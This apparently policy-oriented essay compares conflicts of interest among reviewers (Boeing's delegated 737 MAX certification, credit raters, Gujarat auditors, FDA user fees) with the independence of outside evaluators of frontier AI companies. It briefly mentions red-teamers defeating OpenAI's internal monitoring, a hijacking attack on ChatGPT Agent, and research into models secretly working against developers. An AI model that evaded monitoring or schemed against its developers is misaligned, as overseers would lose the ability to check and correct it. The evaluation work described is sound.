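Aircraft makers employ many of their own reviewers. Under delegated certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards and lets a manufacturer's employees certify on its behalf that a design meets them. The FAA can choose to review any item itself. Until the 2000s, it appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorised the company as an organisation and the company selected the employees.

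Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role while it was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. The US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software acted on false readings from a single sensor and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

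Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, which would have come to $150 million on Southwest's initial firm order of 150. Needing more training would also have made the MAX harder to sell against its Airbus rival.

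The House of Representatives' transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, found that this concern had arisen years before certification. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan.

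An internal Boeing survey from November 2016 suggests that such employees often felt torn. Among respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions rather than proven cases, and employees with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the fear of reporting matters because a review system depends on people being willing to object.

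In its final report, in September 2020, the committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing's management and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. A separate committee appointed by the transportation department took a partly different view in January 2020, concluding that the certification system was effective and recommending that delegation be improved rather than abandoned.

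Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA's own specialists decided how much training pilots needed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. A government reviewer can also fail if the company controls the information or can influence the reviewer's boss.

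There is a good practical case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any inspector, and they can catch a mistake while the design is still easy to change. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. The United States had relied on delegation for decades while flying became far safer. AI developers could make the same case, since few outsiders have the skill, computers or access to test a frontier model thoroughly.

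A firm can employ expert reviewers without putting them under the people who sell the product. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single credit rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so the surveillance team's separation from sales apparently mattered.

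Congress changed the aviation rules in December 2020 but still let manufacturers select employees to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must now approve each of these employees, and they can speak to the FAA directly. The company can be fined if its managers interfere with them. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating work on them.

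In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Investigators traced that accident to missing bolts and poor control of factory work, so it is better evidence about Boeing's manufacturing than about the people who certified its designs.

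The FAA has since returned some responsibility to Boeing. It took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternating weeks with the FAA. It also renewed Boeing's broader authority to certify its own work for three years from June 2025. Alternating weeks let the FAA compare its findings directly with Boeing's, a comparison it lacked when it certified the MAX.

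### What made reviewers lenient

The table sets out the reviewers' positions. New York's garages and Gujarat's ordinary auditors faced nearly every temptation, while the reformed Gujarat system removed most of them.

| Reviewer | Who chose the reviewer? | Did income depend on the verdict? | Could the client go elsewhere? | Who rechecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies rating corporate bonds | The issuer decided whom to pay | Indirectly, through future fees | Partly, since the main agencies rated most bonds anyway | Nobody, until a default years later |
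| New York garages | The driver | Indirectly, through repair work | Yes | The state, occasionally |
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | Yes, through fees and rehiring | Yes | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Chance | Only on its accuracy, from the second year | No | Engineers, for 20% of readings |
| Boeing's certifiers | Boeing | Indirectly, through pay and careers | No, but Boeing controlled their jobs | The FAA, for selected items |

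A fixed fee alone did not protect reviewers from pressure. New York's garages earned the same whether a car passed or failed, but failing it put later business at risk. The client's ability to leave seems to have mattered more than the fee. Boeing's certifiers had no outside customers to lose, but they depended entirely on one employer, and random assignment can't help a reviewer who has only one possible client. For these reviewers, protection has to come from rechecks and from limits on managers' power over their pay and jobs. An AI company's own safety staff are in much the same position, while outside AI evaluators, whom the developer usually chooses, are more like the auditors.

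### Why reputation wasn't enough

In principle, a lenient reviewer should eventually lose the trust that makes its approval worth buying. Let G be what a reviewer gains from one lenient verdict, q the chance that people discover it, and V the future profit the reviewer would then lose. A reviewer that considers only money stays honest if

q × V > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient review is worth $1 million to the reviewer but carries a 10% chance of being discovered and losing a reputation worth $20 million in future profit. The expected loss is $2 million, so the reviewer stays honest. If new competitors reduce that future profit to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and leniency becomes profitable. Rechecks that raise the chance of discovery to 20% would bring the expected loss to $1.6 million, making honesty the more profitable choice again.

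Credit raters' errors were unlikely to be detected for a long time after each rating. A company may first get a rating ten or 20 years before its bond falls due, and a single default is weak evidence of a bad rating, since even sound ratings allow for some defaults. By the time the errors are clear, the people who made them may have left with their bonuses. Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that after the company went public, managers put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that both Moody's and S&P later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

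In New York and Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could bring a reviewer more business. A driver with a faulty car wants a garage known for passing faulty cars, and the owner of a polluting factory wants an auditor known for favorable reports. The people who breathe the air would value a strict reviewer, but they don't choose one. A reputation for honesty attracts business only if the person choosing the reviewer wants the truth or has to satisfy someone who does.

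Reputation has some effect. Becker and Milbourn cite earlier research in which concern for reputation seemed to outweigh the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But strict auditors didn't drive out lenient ones, because most factories needed only a report the regulator would accept, and the regulator rarely checked whether it was true.

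## How independent are outside evaluators of AI companies?

METR takes no money from the AI companies whose models it tests, so it avoids the most obvious problem with Gujarat's auditors, who were paid by the factories they audited. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The same is true of most other outsiders who examine frontier models, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, government institutes in the United States and Britain, and consulting firms such as Accenture. The developer usually chooses whom to invite and can decline to invite them again.

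### Dependence without a fee

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and it does not accept money from employees of frontier AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need for fees from AI developers.

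The evaluator METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI developers. Tokens are the pieces of text that companies count to bill for the use of a model, so free tokens amount to free use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could probably use its donations to pay for the same use of a public model. But it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, or to the records of what that model did inside the company. METR's dependence on companies for access is therefore more serious than its dependence on them for free tokens, and the need for access can influence even an evaluator that doesn't care about money.

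Suppose an evaluator expects to publish four useful reports on one company, and believes that including a harsh passage in the first would create a one-in-three chance of losing access for the other three. On average, the evaluator would lose one report by including it. An evaluator who wanted only to inform the public might therefore soften the passage, unless the public would learn more from it than from a whole report.

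These numbers are invented, but METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, have described a similar worry. They investigated the Hugging Face break-in together, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

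OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site. The investigation took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. With more time, the researchers could have checked more of it themselves.

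Some developers' contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR lets its researchers read test transcripts only from models they have permission to access (METR, 2026). This protects the developers' secrets, but fewer colleagues can check a finding.

Staff also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations. She said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so her old job is little evidence of loyalty to the company. Former employees also know where to look for problems. Moves from evaluators to developers are probably riskier for independence, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason not to offend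 it.

### Government institutes and consulting firms

Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, so neither needs a developer's business, but both test under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test, in which CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. It later combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A company has a good commercial reason to invite tests like this, because it can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them, but it has less reason to welcome a test that might show that a product shouldn't be on sale at all.

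Politics can also restrict government testers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House cancelled the planned signing over concerns about hindering innovation, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order covers only models above a classified threshold, which the National Security Agency sets in consultation with other officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The British institute also depends on the US government, which blocked American developers from giving it early access to their models until the autumn of 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy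 chcą nowego organu*.

Accounting and consulting firms have done narrower jobs. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon by giving two groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to write plans. One group could use Claude without its safeguards, and the other had only basic internet resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) records that Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria. An outside grader makes it harder for a developer to mark its own model leniently, but Deloitte's grading gave no assurance about the rest of Anthropic's safety review.

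Accenture has a broader role and a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

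### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Dario Amodei added that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

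As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, which cited two people familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacted confidential information.

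The companies feared that an evaluator could pass their trade secrets to a rival, which is a fair concern when a lead may last only a few months. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a training method taught a model to deceive people, the public couldn't fully judge the problem without knowing something about the method, and a competitor could learn from the same description.

One precaution under discussion was to have the company's employees watch evaluators at work, which could make staff less willing to speak freely. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban covered whole organisations, it would make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer, because it would have no other companies to work with if that developer withdrew access. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so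 an organisation-wide ban evidently doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic published the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

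CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* places METR in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. A trial period makes sense for security, but it also gives a new evaluator waiting for promotion to a higher tier a reason to please the company.

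### What OpenAI's evaluators received

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

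OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee therefore can't quietly take a problem to Apollo.

METR will examine one project, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that project, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publicly share its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027 on how test results inform release decisions. Goodfire, which studies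 the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The terms vary widely, even within one company:

| Evaluator | Who chose it | Who pays | What it sees | How long | Who may edit its findings |
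|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No end date known | Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Until the review ends | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | No end date known | Anthropic has more say than it does over METR |
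| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, records and approved staff | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions |
| US government testers | The government, if the developer volunteers | Taxpayers | Unreleased models above a threshold | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear |

None of OpenAI's four assessors can read its employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. thezvi worries that the dismissals may make current staff more cautious about talking to assessors.

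OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. It said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its assessors will see more than outsiders usually do, including source code and unreleased models, and even brief access has been useful. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after spending three weeks trying to defeat it. But an employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to each colleague, so the critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a gap that matters more for deployment decisions.

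### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented these agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* divides the commitments into four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they gain access to other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is responsible for ensuring that any problems are fixed.

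The signatories later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The one-page Accord contains no rules on how the outside reviews should work. The government won't appoint a common auditor, and the word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The companies haven't publicly agreed on what the auditor may see, how long it has or whether anyone outside the board will read its findings. A company could meet the December deadline even if it hired a friendly auditor and gave it very little access.

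### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published eight months before the Accord, contains much of the missing detail. It proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, and judge their practices against recognised standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since an audit of last month's model may be of little use in judging this month's.

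Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches best practice in early 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors rely less on the company's word and look more at risks across the organisation. METR's access to Anthropic is a step in this direction. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

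They also propose safeguards for the auditors' independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

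Outside auditors are less independent when the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that would reduce this dependence, but they don't require any particular alternative to be in place before going ahead. Standard terms would stop a company from offering better conditions to a lenient auditor, but the company could still choose the auditor it expected to be lenient. The researchers in Gujarat removed that choice as well. The Accord companies could do the same by paying into a common fund that assigned auditors to each company, though they have not committed to this.

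The proposal's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became normal. These people also know better than most what evaluators currently can't see. The proposal openly acknowledges the risk that audits could become a formality, and the shortage of qualified auditors. That shortage will matter at the end of December, when six large companies will each need an auditor.

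### What an evaluator's objection can do

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found inadequate evidence in Anthropic's February risk report for the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released.

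METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its criticism. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its broadest access, so it evidently didn't punish METR for the criticism. But this tested Anthropic's tolerance less than a warning that threatened a major launch would, because the model was already on sale and METR wasn't asking anyone to withdraw it.

An outside evaluator can veto a release only if a contract or a law gives it that power, and no AI developer is publicly known to have signed such a contract. An evaluator needs good publication rights to embarrass a company that ignores it; otherwise it can only complain in private. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding. His June order on testing also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

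The US government has restricted models by other means. In June, it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to postpone general access and offer the model in limited tiers. METR had evaluated a GPT-5.6 model, Sol, before its release, but had no power to order a delay.

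## What happens when a regulator lives on fees or revenue?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a product, a power that no outside evaluator of AI models has. Drug companies pay for most of its work on new drugs. They can't shop around as New York's drivers could, since no other agency can approve a drug for the American market. But they negotiate with the FDA every five years over how fast it should work, and the fees stop if Congress doesn't renew them. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether this arrangement lets more unsafe drugs through.

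### What drug companies pay for

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Patients' groups and drug companies complained about the wait. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced user fees, which the FDA would collect from the companies whose drugs it reviewed. The FDA would use the money to hire reviewers, and in return it would work to deadlines.

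A company pays the first fee when it applies for approval of a drug. For the financial year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4.6 million and one without costs half that, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company owes this fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It then pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. The FDA sets the rates so that applications bring in 20% of the revenue and the annual fees 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

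Only approved products pay the annual fee, but an extra approval doesn't raise the FDA's planned income, because the FDA first works out the total it needs and then sets rates to raise that amount. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base total at about $1.5 billion, which implies roughly 2,900 paying products. One more approval would lower each product's fee by about $140.

In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The share has since risen to roughly two thirds or more. Fees of all kinds, including those for generic drugs and medical devices, supply about half of the agency's whole budget (RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*). By law, fees can add to the money from Congress but can't replace it.

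The original deadline for a standard drug was 12 months, which the FDA and the industry cut to 10 months starting in 1997. Priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, have a six-month deadline. The FDA promises to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. It can meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, usually in a letter that lists what the company must fix. For most novel drugs, the deadline now runs from about two months after the company applies, which is consistent with the Chamber of Commerce's median approval times of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones.

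Steven Grossman, a policy consultant, told BioSpace that the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes" (BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*). The approval figures partly support him. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard applications filed in the 2024 financial year. It turned down or had yet to approve the rest, although their makers had paid the same fee.

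### Staff, deadlines and dependence

The 1992 law changed how many reviewers the FDA had, how long they could take and who paid them. Comparing drug safety before and after the law can't separate the effects of these three changes, but the timing of approvals helps separate them.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Regardless of review deadlines, for every 100 extra people at the FDA's drug centre, a drug still under review was roughly 10% more likely to be approved in any given month.

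Deadlines also made approvals bunch in the last month before they expired. Once the six-month deadline was in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in its eighth, after the deadline had passed. Before 1992, there was no such peak in the sixth month. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. Extra reviewers would speed up work in general, but they wouldn't make approvals bunch in a particular month.

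The effect of depending on industry money is the hardest to measure, because almost every new drug since 1992 has gone through the same fee-funded system. Researchers can see how the companies that pay the fees use their position. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals and put them in a written agreement. In March 2026, eight FDA officials discussed the financial terms with seven industry representatives, some from companies such as Bayer and Vertex, according to FDA minutes (2026). A month earlier, industry negotiators had questioned why the FDA's payroll spending rose in a year when it cut staff (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026).

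Drug companies help set the FDA's budget and timetable, although they have no formal say in whether it approves a particular drug. Consumer groups have less influence. The FDA met them separately in April 2026 to outline the proposed agreement, and they raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

Dependence on fees also makes review deadlines harder to ignore. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. A missed deadline would be obvious immediately, while the harm from a hasty approval might take years to appear and might never be traced to the review.

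### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the rush of the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at any other point. Among the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), compared with 3% of the others. Industry fees helped fund the reviews of both groups, so that funding alone can't explain the difference.

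The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter and his co-authors had put fewer than a third of drugs in that group. Part of the disagreement may come from drugs that the FDA first turned down, because each resubmission gets a new deadline.

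Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records also lacked many. He published his data and corrected the results. In the corrected results, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

The gap was still large, but those percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result could therefore depend on which drugs counted as near a deadline, which is the point in dispute.

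The 2012 follow-up covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, priority status and how many earlier drugs treated the same condition. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to have a dosage form disappear from the market, but not significantly so. The estimates are imprecise because so few drugs receive new black-box warnings or are withdrawn. For withdrawals, the range runs from about 1.5 times the odds to more than 30 times.

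Carpenter and colleagues think the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence is weaker for drugs approved in the last two months, since only one of two statistical models showed a clear difference in how often committees reviewed them.

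Drugs that are harder to evaluate might also take longer to review and cause more problems later, whether or not anyone hurried. That can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer to review. But the FDA did not set review times at random, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference between the groups could remain.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding itself in *Time Enough for Safety*. They write that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious factors. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had a stake in the answer as an economist at the FDA, and so did Carpenter, who had spent four years defending his result.

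The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is strong, since the peaks in approvals appeared with the deadlines and moved when the deadlines did. The evidence that the deadlines make drugs less safe is suggestive but depends on a few dozen disputed cases. The FDA seems to have thought the deadlines too rigid, because it began to apply them less strictly in spring 2008.

### Life-years gained and lost

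Patients can also die waiting for approval of a drug that works. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the benefits of faster review with the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe. They estimated that the user-fee law was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to society, with $7 billion to $11 billion going to drug makers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. They converted the total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

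They put the loss at no more than 56,000 life-years, a deliberately pessimistic estimate. They attributed to the law every safety withdrawal among drugs that companies submitted in its first ten years, even though the FDA had approved dangerous drugs before 1992. They also assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. On these figures, the law saved at least two and a half times as many life-years as were lost.

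But Philipson and colleagues estimated the gain from drug sales, not from a count of patients who lived longer. Their figures imply that they converted every $100,000 of economic benefit, including the benefit to drug makers, into one life-year. If only consumers' gains counted, the same rate would give 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That range is still above the harm estimate of 56,000, but its low end is close. The harm estimate also covers only drugs that left the market, so it excludes patients injured by drugs that stayed on sale with inadequate warnings.

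Philipson and Sun make a similar comparison in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a loss of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Pairing the smallest gain with the largest loss leaves a net benefit of only $1.4 billion, but that loss is exaggerated.

This research is compatible with Carpenter's, because Philipson and colleagues evaluated the whole law, including the extra reviewers, while Carpenter and colleagues studied what happened close to a deadline. Faster review may have saved many lives while the rush at the end made some approvals worse, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could still have done more good than harm. If both are right, the FDA should keep the extra staff and give reviewers more time when a serious question is still open at the deadline.

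The Chamber of Commerce also credits the law with changing where new medicines are approved first. In 1992, 70% won approval abroad before they did in the United States, whereas about 70% now win it in the United States first. This change is evidence of faster access, but the figure also depends on other countries' regulators and where companies choose to apply first.

### The 2026 renewal and faster reviews

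The current fee agreement expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published a proposed replacement in August 2026 and must send it to Congress by 15 January 2027. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new option to extend a deadline once if a pre-approval inspection has found manufacturing problems and the company has responded to them. The FDA would also have an outside organisation assess its first-round reviews. Separate changes to the law could use the fees to encourage companies to run clinical trials in the United States.

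The extension would ease deadline pressure, but only for manufacturing faults. A reviewer who noticed a worrying pattern of heart attacks in the ninth month of a review would get no extra time. The industry wants the extension instead because, the Chamber of Commerce complains, the FDA rejects too many applications that it later approves, often over problems at a factory rather than with the drug. Rejecting such a drug lets the FDA meet its deadline but keeps patients waiting, so a deadline can cause needless delays as well as mistaken approvals.

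The FDA has also tried much shorter reviews. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which it announced in June 2025, selected companies can get a decision in one to two months, though the agency can take longer if the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. It selects companies for reasons such as meeting an urgent health need, making a drug in the United States or lowering its price. The first approval, in December 2025, went to an antibiotic that doctors had known for years, so it provided little evidence about whether the agency could judge a new drug that quickly.

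The voucher ties review speed less closely to medical need than the older priority system does. A cheaper drug or an American factory may be good for the public, but neither makes the safety data quicker to check. Political appointees also influence the FDA in ways unrelated to fees. BioSpace reports that the agency reversed some earlier guidance on rare diseases under commissioner Marty Makary, and that some recommendations changed again after he left in the spring of 2026.

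### The agency that leased, collected and inspected

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had a different conflict of interest. From 1982 it leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and oversaw the safety of their drilling. By the late 2000s it was collecting more than $13 billion in a typical year. Most of that went to the Treasury and other public funds, so the MMS did not depend on this revenue for its budget as the FDA depends on its fees. But presidents, Congress and coastal states all wanted the money, much as a local government may want the taxes from a data centre, and a safety rule that slowed drilling would delay that revenue.

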